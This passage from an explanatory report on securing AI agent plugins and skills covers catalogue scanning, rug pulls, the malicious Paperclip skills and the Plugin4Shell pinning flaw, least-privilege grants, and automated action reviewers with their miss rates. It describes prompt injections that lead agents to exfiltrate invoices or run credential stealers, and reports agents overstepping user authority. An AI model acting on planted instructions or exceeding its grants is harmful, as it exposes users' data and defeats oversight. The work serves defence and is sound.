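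A second check can remove many false alarms. Suppose the large catalogue runs another equally accurate scanner on the 2,088 extensions that the first one flagged, and blocks only those that both flag. If the scanners erred independently, both would flag 81 malicious extensions and only about 40 harmless ones, but nine more malicious extensions would get through than with the first scanner alone. Real scanners can share a weakness, as Unit 42's oversized file shows, and scanners that look for different things will disagree even when both work properly.

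Warnings avoid the harm of blocking, but they are easy to overuse. Permission to read a mailbox is powerful, so a legitimate mail plugin and a malicious one could get the same warning. When more than a third of a catalogue carries a warning, users have little reason to take any one of them seriously. A person could sort the suspicious skills further, but reviewing the 25,504 on ClawHub at ten minutes each would take one reviewer about two years of full-time work. If a catalogue has few reviewers, they would do better to begin with extensions that can read private data and send it elsewhere.

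### When a hosted tool changes

An approval applies to the extension as it was when it was reviewed. OpenAI scans remote MCP servers daily for changes their publishers have made since then.

Suppose the mail company adds a line to the description of "send mail" that tells the agent to include the user's latest invoice with every message. If the scan flags the change, OpenAI holds it back, and ChatGPT keeps using the previously approved description. Harmless changes to the plugin's other tools can still go live. A new tool, such as "delete mail", stays unavailable until it is approved, while a tool the company has removed disappears after the scan. The company can correct the description and ask for another scan without waiting for the next day.

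The hold protects well against a hostile description, because the agent never reads it. The hold does not stop the company from running new code on its server. OpenAI tells publishers to keep their servers compatible with the approved description while an update is on hold, which would be unnecessary if the hold also applied to the server.

The scan would also miss a server that starts sending hidden copies of messages, as in the earlier example, because the description stays the same. Repeating the original tests could reveal the copies. A reviewer could send a message from a test mailbox and check every recipient the mail provider recorded, instead of relying on the tool's report. OpenAI asks publishers to keep the test account working for later reviews, so it could repeat these tests. A dishonest publisher could still recognise the test account and behave properly only there. Using new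 accounts that the publisher does not know about would make this harder.

Security researchers call it a rug pull when a server changes its behaviour after gaining people's trust. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of the official MCP Registry, looks for such changes by comparing successive versions of each server. It checks its automated counts against hand-labelled samples, because many changes are innocent.

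*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), which followed MCP descriptions for 89 days, found that a catalogue leaves too many outdated descriptions unchecked if it tries to save effort by rescanning the servers that have changed most often in the past. It recommends tying each approval to the exact text that someone reviewed, and also checking the whole catalogue periodically. The study measured only descriptions, and how often a catalogue should rescan the live tools is still an open question.

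### Skills that became malicious later

Attackers can also get a harmless extension listed, then change it after people start using it. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* documents a case from July 2026 on skills.sh, a catalogue run by the cloud company Vercel. The catalogue lists skills that publishers keep in their own repositories, so a publisher can change a skill without uploading it to skills.sh again.

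On 2 July, an attacker copied the project behind Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and published it under a similar name. The copied skills were in the skills.sh catalogue by 5 July, when their text was still harmless. On 11 July, the attacker added instructions that led agents to run software that stole credentials. The skills ranked eighth on the catalogue's trending list that day.

The harmful instructions were in a setup document that the agent would open only when it needed to install Paperclip. Anyone who read only each skill's main file would have seen a description of a legitimate task. A review therefore has to cover every document that a skill tells the agent to open, including those in other skills.

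Zenity Labs noticed the skills on 1 August, three weeks after the change. Vercel and GitHub, which hosted the repositories, removed them within 12 hours of hearing from the researchers. The same attacker had tried to distribute malware through two packages on PyPI, the main public store of Python code. Defenders spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour. PyPI has had years to build a community of people and companies that watch new uploads, while catalogues of skills are much newer.

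The skills had more than 1.7 million installs in total by the time Vercel removed them. The number of victims could be much lower, because one person could install several of the skills, or the same skill more than once. Removing the listings left existing copies in place, and TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that users have to delete those themselves.

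### Version pinning and Plugin4Shell

Version pinning is meant to prevent this kind of substitution. After a plugin is reviewed, the catalogue records a commit hash, a 40-character string that identifies one exact snapshot of the code. The agent should install only that snapshot, even if the publisher has since changed the repository.

Without a pin, an agent takes whatever is in the repository at that moment. Red Hat (2026), a business software company, warns of this in its advice on plugins for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. If someone adds a malicious change to the main version of an unpinned plugin, everyone who installs or reinstalls it afterwards gets that change.

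A pin works only if the agent checks what it has installed. In September 2026, the security company AIR disclosed that four major coding agents (Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI) did not. AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, named after the flaw, explains that each agent requested the pinned snapshot but never confirmed that the code it received was that snapshot. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could make the agent install different code and still report that everything matched the pin. The user did not have to click on anything.

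The attacker needed control of the repository, but the publisher would have this, and so would anyone who took over its account. AIR says it had earlier found 925 skills in use whose repositories outsiders could take over or had taken over, affecting 134,000 agents. AIR sells a product that it says protected its customers from Plugin4Shell, so it has a commercial interest in the problem looking serious. But two of the makers changed their agents in response, which supports the main finding.

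Constantin (2026) reported in *Plugin4Shell* that Anthropic had fixed the flaw in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI had fixed it in Codex 0.146.0. As of 21 September, Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot. Google did not plan to fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product. The fix is short. After the agent fetches the code, it compares the snapshot on disk with the pin and stops if they differ.

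The failure came after review, on the user's machine, so a catalogue could not have fully solved this problem by reviewing plugins more carefully. Even an organisation that had inspected a plugin line by line was exposed. Users of an old version of an affected agent remain exposed until they update it.

Even a working pin covers only the files in the snapshot. It does not prevent changes in how a remote mail server behaves or in anything a skill tells the agent to download later. In the campaign Koi found, the malware was on an outside website, so attackers could have replaced it without changing the skill. Anthropic's ban on fetching instructions from elsewhere therefore makes a pin more useful, as long as reviewers enforce it.

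Pinning also means that users don't get improvements until the catalogue approves a newer version. But if updates install automatically, a bad one can spread before anyone has looked at it. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) describes a malicious version of Nx Console, an add-on for Microsoft's code editor VS Code. The add-on had a verified publisher and about 2.2 million installs. The malicious version was available for about 18 minutes in May 2026, but GitHub named it as the source of a break-in in which attackers copied some 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories.

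A scan that runs once a day would have about a 1 in 80 chance of falling within an 18-minute window. A waiting period would have worked better here, because if every machine had waited a day before installing the new version, it would already have been gone. The same delay would not have stopped the altered Paperclip skills, which nobody reported for three weeks, and it would also hold back security fixes for a day. A catalogue can shorten the wait for such fixes by letting a publisher ask for an urgent review, so that a person examines the fix and releases it early.

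## Limiting what an installed extension can reach

A mail plugin can pass every review and still do damage if a planted message redirects the agent using it. A gatekeeper can limit that damage in advance by giving the plugin only the authority it needs for its task, which is known as the principle of least privilege.

Surapani and colleagues argue that limiting access matters more for agents than for ordinary software but is harder to achieve, because developers want flexible agents and are tempted to give them many tools and credentials at the start. They propose limiting which tools an agent can see, when it may call them, what details it may put in a request, and how much data it gets back.

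An agent also needs some freedom to search because, as Zhou and Zhang point out, it may not know which records it needs until it has looked at others. The first grant therefore has to allow useful searching while limiting what the agent can do next.

### Good and bad grants

Suppose a user wants the mail plugin to find invoices and send them to her accountant. A precise grant would specify the resource, the operation, the recipient, the amount and the expiry date.

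| Part of the grant | Bad grant | Good grant |
|---|---|---|
| Resource | The whole mailbox | Messages in the "Invoices" folder |
| Operation | Read, draft, send and permanently delete | Search, save drafts and send |
| Recipient | Anyone | The accountant's address |
| Amount | No limit | Ten messages |
| Expiry | None | 30 days from now |

A planted instruction to forward the invoices to a stranger could succeed under the bad grant, but under the good one, the program checking the request would refuse it because the address is not the accountant's.

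Even with the good grant, the agent could send the accountant the wrong invoice, and the plugin's server could keep a copy of anything it reads. The good grant is also less convenient, since the user has to extend it before the agent can write to anyone else.

### What OAuth scopes can express

Online services commonly issue grants through OAuth, an open standard that lets a program use someone's account without her password:

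1. The plugin sends the user to her mail provider's sign-in page and requests certain scopes.
2. She signs in and approves the request.
3. The provider gives the plugin an access token, a credential that works only for those scopes.
4. The plugin attaches the token to each request, and the provider refuses any operation outside the scopes.

The provider decides which scopes exist. Google offers one for reading Gmail messages and settings, which would cover "search mail", and another for sending, which would cover "send mail". But every Gmail scope that covers drafts also covers sending. If the user removes "send mail" from her agent and keeps "save draft", the plugin's server still holds a token that allows sending. The agent can no longer call "send mail", but a dishonest publisher could use the token to send mail in her name.

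None of the Gmail scopes limits the recipient, the folder or the number of messages, so a program between the agent and Gmail has to enforce those parts of the good grant.

OAuth itself can carry more detail. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, 2023) defines a structured request that can include, for example, a payment of €123.50 to a named merchant's account. A mail provider could accept a similar request to send ten messages to one address, but it would have to define the fields and enforce the limits.

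More detailed grants are harder to compare. Lodderstedt and colleagues note that there is no standard way to tell whether one detailed request covers more access than another, because each service defines the fields differently. If an updated mail plugin requests a new grant, the gatekeeper needs provider-specific rules to tell whether that grant would expand the plugin's access.

A token's contents also stay the same after the provider issues it, even if circumstances change. In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) propose checking conditions each time an agent acts. For example, an employee could let an agent read her mailbox only while the agent is running inside the company's network.

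### How people read permission lists

Early Android phones showed a list of permissions before installing an app, and the user had to accept them all or cancel. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) tested whether this worked by surveying 308 Android users online and interviewing and observing 25 others in a laboratory.

Only 17% of the survey respondents, and the same share of the laboratory participants, paid attention to permissions during an installation. Just 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed, and 42% of the laboratory participants did not know that permissions existed. But a fifth of the laboratory participants could describe in detail a time they had cancelled an installation because of permissions.

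Android later switched to asking users for a permission, such as camera access, when an app first needs it. The switch was gradual. According to *Delaying Informed Consent* (2019), apps built for the older version could keep requesting everything at download and still work fully, although they did not get new features. An agent platform that introduces narrower grants could avoid this delay by setting a deadline for existing plugins to adopt them.

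People still grant most permissions that an app requests at the time of use. *Exploring decision making with Android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys* (Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues, 2017) reports a six-week study in which 157 people accepted 84% of requests.

People do respond to context, however. *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement with Android* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2021) followed 1,719 people in ten countries and regions as they used their own phones for 30 days. Participants were more than twice as likely to refuse a request they had not expected. They refused 15.4% of requests without an explanation and 7.1% of those with one. They may not have understood the explained requests better, because an earlier study cited in the paper found that many apps gave incorrect explanations.

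A mail plugin should ask for permission to send when the user first wants it to send something, because she can then check the request against what she is trying to do. Asking too often would tire her.

### Computing the smallest grant

Software can work out which permissions a task needs, which leaves the user less to judge. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, built a system that does this between an agent and the services it uses:

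1. MiniScope takes from each service's documentation which scopes allow which operations. It ranks one scope above another if it allows everything the other does and more.
2. The agent submits a plan listing the operations it intends to carry out.
3. A solver finds the cheapest set of scopes that covers the plan.
4. If the user has not already granted those scopes, MiniScope asks her. She can allow them once, for the session or permanently, or refuse.
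5. MiniScope checks each operation before passing it on with the user's real credentials, which the agent never sees.

For the third step, let *x*ₛ be 1 if the solver selects scope *s* and 0 if it does not. The solver minimises:

total cost = Σ cost(*s*) × *x*ₛ

Each operation in the plan needs at least one selected scope that allows it. Zhu and colleagues base a scope's weight on how many operations it allows.

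Suppose the mail plugin needs to save one message as a draft and send another. In this invented example, a "send" scope allows 2 operations, a "compose" scope allows 10, including drafting and sending, and a "modify" scope allows 40, including everything in the other two. Picking the smallest scope for each operation separately would give "send" plus "compose", whose counts add up to 12. The solver picks "compose" alone because it covers both operations with a count of 10, compared with 40 for "modify".

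Zhu and colleagues used the solver to check real products. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes covering 50 operations, though its tools needed only 32. The scopes Claude's connector requested covered exactly 32. In tests on ten applications, MiniScope added only 1–6% to the time an agent took, though a language model wrote the test requests.

MiniScope can stop a planted instruction that needs a new scope. In one example, the user asks her agent to reply to an email, and the email contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. Deletion requires broader access, so MiniScope prompts the user, who can refuse. But if she has already granted permission to send email, a planted instruction to forward her invoices needs no new scope, and MiniScope would let it through. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest also checking details such as the recipient.

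Counting operations is a crude measure of risk. A scope that only allows sending mail scores very low, even though sending is how the invoices would leave the mailbox.

Some tasks have no single smallest grant. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, examined the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. For 30–33% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to Microsoft services, at least two grants were sufficient and neither contained the other. The share was 3.2% for tasks built from Google's resources. Xu generated the tasks from the tables, so these figures do not measure how often users would face such a choice.

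For example, an agent using BigQuery, Google's data analysis service, can read a project's basic details with a grant that covers 286 operations, some of which change data, across 10 services. It can also use a read-only grant that covers 565 operations across 27 services. Which grant is safer depends on whether the main worry is that the agent might change something or how many services it can reach. Xu recommends showing such alternatives to whoever approves the grant, because if the solver returns only one, the approver can't see that there is a choice.

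Models have become better at choosing grants themselves. Zhu and colleagues found that leading models from 2025 matched the solver's answer 70–83% of the time. In Xu's easier test, six newer models chose from a list, and 99% of the time they picked a grant with no smaller alternative inside it. But in 22% of their choices, another option was at least as good on all four of Xu's risk measures.

### Sorting tools by consequence

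A gatekeeper can also vary its rules according to the harm a tool could do. The Model Context Protocol lets publishers annotate their tools for this purpose. The three annotations OpenAI requires are "read-only", "destructive" for tools that may make irreversible changes, and "open-world" for tools that can deal with public or open-ended sources and destinations.

A fourth annotation shows whether an agent can safely repeat a call. If a publisher omits the annotations, the tool is treated by default as able to change things and as possibly destructive and open-world.

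OpenAI warns that annotations, such as a read-only label, inform safeguards but "do not grant permission". A plugin needs the right scope to send mail, regardless of its labels. The Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers add that a dishonest server could mark a tool as read-only and then delete files, so agents should not rely on labels from servers they do not trust. An agent that skips approval for every tool marked read-only would give dishonest publishers a reason to mislabel their tools.

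Even when publishers label their tools honestly, the labels can leave out a risk. OpenAI lets publishers mark a tool as not open-world if it works within a private account, so "search mail" could qualify. But the mailbox contains messages from strangers, which is how the planted instruction reaches the agent. The protocol's maintainers recommend treating anything from outside as untrusted, even if it arrives through a read-only tool.

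The maintainers also stress that a tool's risk depends on the agent's other tools. They cite the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. "Search mail" provides the first two and "send mail" the third, so the mail plugin alone completes the trifecta. A platform could require approval for open-world tools once an agent has read private data, but then almost every reply sent through the mail plugin would need approval.

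### Whose rule applies

*Agent tool governance* describes a beta feature of GitLab, a software development platform, that lets administrators control its agents' tools. GitLab sorts the tools into those that read, write or delete, and an administrator can set each tool to "Always Allow", "Always Ask" or "Always Deny". Under "Always Ask", the user sees the action the agent proposes and can approve or reject it. Under "Always Deny", the agent does not see the tool.

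GitLab does not offer the invented mail plugin, but its categories would sort the three tools like this:

| Tool | Read-only | Destructive | Open-world | GitLab category and default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search mail | Yes | No | No | Read: always allow |
| Save draft | No | No, if it only adds drafts | No | Write: always ask |
| Send mail | No | Yes | Yes | Write: always ask |

GitLab's categories group saving a draft with sending a message, while the annotations separate them. If an administrator allowed all write actions to avoid being interrupted, she would also allow sending, so she should set the rule for "send mail" separately.

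GitLab's documentation is inconsistent about the defaults. It lists "Always Ask" for writing and deleting, but also states that a tool with no configured rule is always allowed. Until GitLab clarifies this, administrators should set a rule for every tool that matters. GitLab handles technical faults more cautiously, giving the agent no tools if the governance service keeps failing.

When the platform, employer and user set different rules, the safest approach is to apply the strictest one, as ChatGPT does. For example, if the platform allows "send mail", the employer requires approval and the user blocks it, the agent cannot send mail. Zhou and Zhang similarly treat the user's grant as limited by her organisation's policy.

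GitLab follows the same principle between two levels of administrator. A project's rule can be stricter than the rule for its group of projects, but not looser. However, a group's owner can replace GitLab's default of asking with "Always Allow".

Ordinary users have less control under GitLab's scheme because only owners and maintainers set the rules. If an administrator chooses "Always Allow", users get no chance to refuse. Applying the strictest rule protects users' choices only if they can set rules of their own.

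### What current systems achieve

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed proposed systems that let each user have their own permission policy. Between April and early June 2026, they collected 30 candidates by starting with prominent papers and following citations to related work. They dropped nine that covered only standalone language models, applied the same policy to every user, or described no concrete system. The remaining 21 were eight peer-reviewed papers, twelve preprints and one open-source project.

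They classified the systems by how a policy gets from the user to the agent:

| Stage | What happens | Approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Specifying | The user expresses what she wants | Plain language, fixed choices, structured rules or program code |
| Deriving | The system turns this into an internal policy | A model predicts or translates it, ordinary code converts it, or the system uses the user's policy exactly |
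| Enforcing | The system checks what the agent does | A model judges each action, ordinary code checks it, or the user decides |

Twelve systems aimed to reduce the user's effort, eleven gave their policies a formal basis, and twelve enforced them deterministically, without letting a model judge compliance. Michael and Roesner conclude that none fully achieved all three. MiniScope, for example, has a formal method and deterministic checks, but relies on the user to answer permission requests.

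Their lists do not entirely support this conclusion. They place one system, FORGE, in all three groups without explaining why it falls short. It may fall short because it uses a model to translate the user's plain-language policy into formal rules. If the translation is wrong, FORGE could reliably enforce a rule the user did not want.

Only six of the 21 systems clearly let users change or revoke permissions later. This is a serious gap because users may not realise a permission was too broad until they see what the agent does with it.

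Michael and Roesner also tested five commercial agents: Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT's chat and agent modes. They used new accounts, gave the agents access to a test Gmail account or a folder where possible, and tried tasks under each available setting. Then they revoked access and tried the tasks again. They could not inspect the companies' internal systems, and the products may have changed since the tests in May and June.

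The settings did not always work as their names suggested. Claude created an email draft without asking, even though its permission for creating drafts was set to "Needs approval". The researchers reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. Users could prevent it only by blocking the tool entirely.

ChatGPT's chat mode required the user's approval before every action covered by a permission. The researchers found no way to approve actions in advance, though OpenAI now offers looser settings. ChatGPT's agent mode had no permission settings for its remote browser, which it could use to reach Gmail without the user's approval. A user could therefore restrict the Gmail connection in chat mode while agent mode could still reach the same mailbox through the browser.

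Claude Cowork, which works with files on the user's computer, asked for permission to delete files in a folder. Once the user agreed, she could not withdraw that permission from the session. New sessions started without it, but the old one stayed in the app's history and still had the permission if she reopened it. As far as the researchers could tell, she could remove the permission permanently only by uninstalling the app or, where possible, through her computer's operating system.

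## Approving individual actions

A scope limits what the mail plugin can do. Within that limit, someone or something still has to decide whether to send a particular message. There are four common ways to make this decision, and most agents combine them.

| Method | How it would handle "send mail" | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a person each time | The user sees a permission prompt showing the message and approves or refuses it | She knows things nobody has written down, such as that she changed accountants last week | She has to be there, and she may stop reading |
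| Fixed rules | Software checks the recipient against a list | The same request always gets the same answer | Many conditions don't fit a simple pattern |
| Sandbox | The agent works in a closed environment with no route to the mail provider | Damage stays inside | So does the mail |
| Automated reviewer | A second model compares the message with what the user asked for | It can judge cases that no rule foresaw, and it doesn't get tired | Its mistakes are hard to predict |

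Fixed rules cannot enforce many of the instructions that developers give agents. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compared the security instructions that developers write for Claude Code with the product's built-in controls. An automated analysis put the share covered by the controls at 16.6%, and human annotators found that estimate too high. For example, permission patterns cannot enforce "Never commit secrets" because they do not inspect the contents of files.

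Sandboxes work well for coding, where much of the work stays on one machine. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic figure that sandboxing reduced permission prompts in Claude Code by 84%. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) calls sandboxes high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation.

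### How people respond to permission prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, so a careful user would approve nearly all of them too. A better sign of approval fatigue is how many people turn the prompts off. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

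For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Just under half said they read requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve by default. These answers are self-reported, so people may pay less attention than they say. One interviewee said that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster. Salerno and colleagues warn platforms not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may only show that someone is tired.

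Even an attentive user may not be able to judge an approval prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users let actions through automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files.

Users could avoid some prompts by setting rules in advance, but this can backfire. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided on every action. In a second group, a model let eight of the requested actions through and referred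 the other ten actions, including all seven excessive ones, to the user. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money.

People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones. The group with the model blocked 53.9%, and the group that set its own rules blocked only about 40%. People in that last group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so the rules settled few decisions, and they then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about.

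In the second group, the model identified every excessive action, but people still approved 46% of them. An automated reviewer therefore achieves much less by detecting a bad action if it then returns the decision to someone who is likely to approve it.

### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Auto mode lets a model block actions without asking the user. Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. By 12 November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode. Non-interactive sessions and a configuration for US health data still started with manual approval.

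An action goes through these steps:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, run immediately. So do actions that the user's own rules allow, although auto mode suspends rules broad enough to let almost any code run.
2. Edits to files inside the project also run without review, because developers normally keep a history of these files and can inspect or reverse the changes.
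3. Everything else goes to a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block the action. This includes shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services, so the mail plugin's "send mail" would come here. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking.
4. If the first stage flags the action, a second stage reasons about it before making the final decision.
5. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If no person is available, it ends the session.

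The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the documents the agent has read. This keeps the agent's arguments and any text planted in a document from influencing the classifier directly. But the classifier may be unable to tell where a detail came from. If the agent proposes to email an address the user never mentioned, the classifier can't determine whether it came from the user's address book or a stranger's message. A separate check scans what the agent reads and adds a warning if the text looks like prompt injection.

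The classifier's instructions also require it to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A request to "clean up old branches", for example, doesn't authorise the agent to delete shared copies of a team's code. Anthropic has since added hard denials for a few kinds of action, such as sending secrets outside the organisation. The classifier should never approve these actions, so a user who wants one has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

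In March, Anthropic reported that the full process blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its own employees' agents. The first stage alone would have blocked 8.5%. The second stage therefore prevents most mistaken blocks, but it also lets more dangerous actions through. The full process missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had overreached, compared with 6.6% for the first stage alone. With so few cases, the full process's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

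In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but inferred too much from something the user had said. Anthropic concluded that auto mode was much safer than skipping checks, but arguably less safe than carefully reviewing every action.

### People and the classifier on the same commands

By August, Anthropic was making a stronger claim, that auto mode matched or beat manual review on every measure it had tested. Its main evidence was an experiment with 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor. The testers did coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

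The testers blocked 143 of the commands, and the classifier blocked 937. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers blocked only six that the classifier allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
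| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier alone caught 89.0% of the commands. If either the classifier or the tester could have blocked a command, the two together would have caught 943, or 89.6%. That is about half a percentage point more than the classifier caught alone and 76 points more than the tester caught alone.

The testers caught about 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it caught. The commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to recognise as well.

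Fatigue explains only part of the testers' poor results. Even early in a session, they blocked only about 17% of dangerous commands, and this fell to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Showing them fewer prompts would therefore not have been enough.

People did much better in Yan's experiment, where their only task was to supervise. They read plain-language descriptions of the actions, more than a third of which were excessive. Anthropic's testers were busy coding when a single dangerous command appeared among routine ones. The tasks differ too much to compare the two rates directly, but the results suggest that how often people catch actions they should reject depends heavily on how and when they are asked for approval.

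Anthropic's study supports using the classifier in place of someone who clicks through prompts while doing other work. It is weaker evidence about a developer protecting her own code. The testers had no project of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than she would be, though knowing about the evaluation could have made them more careful. Anthropic also chose the dangerous commands and made them obvious. Real overreach often depends on what the user meant, which is harder to judge from a command.

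A reviewer also has to let safe commands through, since one that blocked everything would have scored 100% on catching dangerous ones. Anthropic's August announcement doesn't give a rate of mistaken blocks for the testers or the classifier. The 0.4% rate from March came from different actions and an earlier version of the classifier.

### Anthropic's evidence from real sessions and attacks

Anthropic also looked at real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode.

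These sessions are more realistic than the tester study, but users chose their own modes, and those who approved actions by hand may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the percentage for auto mode would be lower even if the mode prevented nothing.

Anthropic had two outside companies test auto mode's resistance to attack. Apollo Research, an AI safety startup, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement extended to a set of attacks that Apollo had kept secret from Anthropic, where the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed.

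Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time with permission checks off, so auto mode had almost no successful attacks to prevent.

The same test is better evidence for OpenAI's reviewer, even though Anthropic published it to promote its own reviewer. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time when Codex had full access and 5.83% with automated review. OpenAI had updated its reviewer by the time Anthropic published the results, so the newer version may do better.

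In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that automated review is better than constant prompts, but notes that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He wants more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results, and prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm if an attack succeeded.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

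In Codex, the agent can work freely inside a sandbox but has to ask before going beyond it. An automated reviewer can answer these requests. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that turning on the reviewer changes only who answers them and leaves the sandbox's limits as they were.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect of automatic review with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the seven and stopped to ask the user about the other three. Under manual approval, the user would have had to answer all 720 requests.

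OpenAI's Auto-review approves 99.1% of the requests it receives, an even higher share than people approve in Claude Code. The actions a reviewer refuses are a more useful measure than its approval rate, because a high approval rate doesn't prove that it is careless. Auto-review refused 90.3% of synthetic overreaching actions and 99.3% of attempts by prompt injections to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. The latter figure falls to 90.2% when attempts to delete or tamper with data are included, though Trębacz and colleagues argue that many of the extra misses were not serious.

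They caution that Auto-review is not a security guarantee and do not regard it as protection against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Testers at OpenAI were able to mislead it in some cases, and it does not check what an agent does inside the sandbox.

### What independent tests found

Automated reviewers do much worse when the user's request is vague. Ji and colleagues gave Claude Code 128 tasks such as cancelling "my stale job" on a shared computer system, where similar jobs belonged to other people. In April 2026, its auto mode let through 81.0% of the changes that went beyond the user's authority.

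Part of the reason is that the classifier doesn't review every action. Auto mode allows file edits inside the project without review, and these made up 36.8% of all changes in the test. A history of earlier versions helps less if a file controls something live, such as a list of running jobs, but teams can reduce this risk by keeping such files out of the project folder. Even among the actions it did review, the classifier missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones.

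Ji and colleagues stress that their results are not comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous tasks. They also tested an early version with an older model.

The problem persisted in newer versions. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran the same tasks in November on Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The reviewers approved between 54% and 93% of the out-of-scope actions that their agents proposed:

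| Agent | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

Each reviewer judged a different agent's actions, so the table is not a ranking. Using a stronger model as the reviewer didn't reliably help. In Claude Code, misses fell from ten of 24 to one, but only because the stronger model refused to answer in the second stage, which the product treats as a block. Mistaken blocks on a separate set of 224 authorised actions rose from 23 to 134.

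The main cause was missing information. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, a user asked an agent to delete old files from an experiment without saying to delete only her own. She would have known this, but the reviewer could not find out.

A reviewer may also need to know what a command will do. The same cleanup command might remove temporary files in one project and the source code in another. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen et al., 2026) describes Caper, a system that runs each command in a sandbox first. Caper gives a model a short report of the effects, then keeps the changes if the model approves and reverses them otherwise.

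Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 102 tasks in which a routine command had a hidden harmful effect. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the tasks under Claude Code's auto mode and in 6.9% after they replaced its classifier with Caper. Caper blocked 2% of matching harmless commands. Both systems used models from companies other than Anthropic, so 62.7% isn't the rate for Claude Code as Anthropic ships it.

Previewing effects could help with files, but Caper can't recall a message that has left the sandbox. A mail plugin would need to hold the message until the reviewer approved it.

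### Approving a plan

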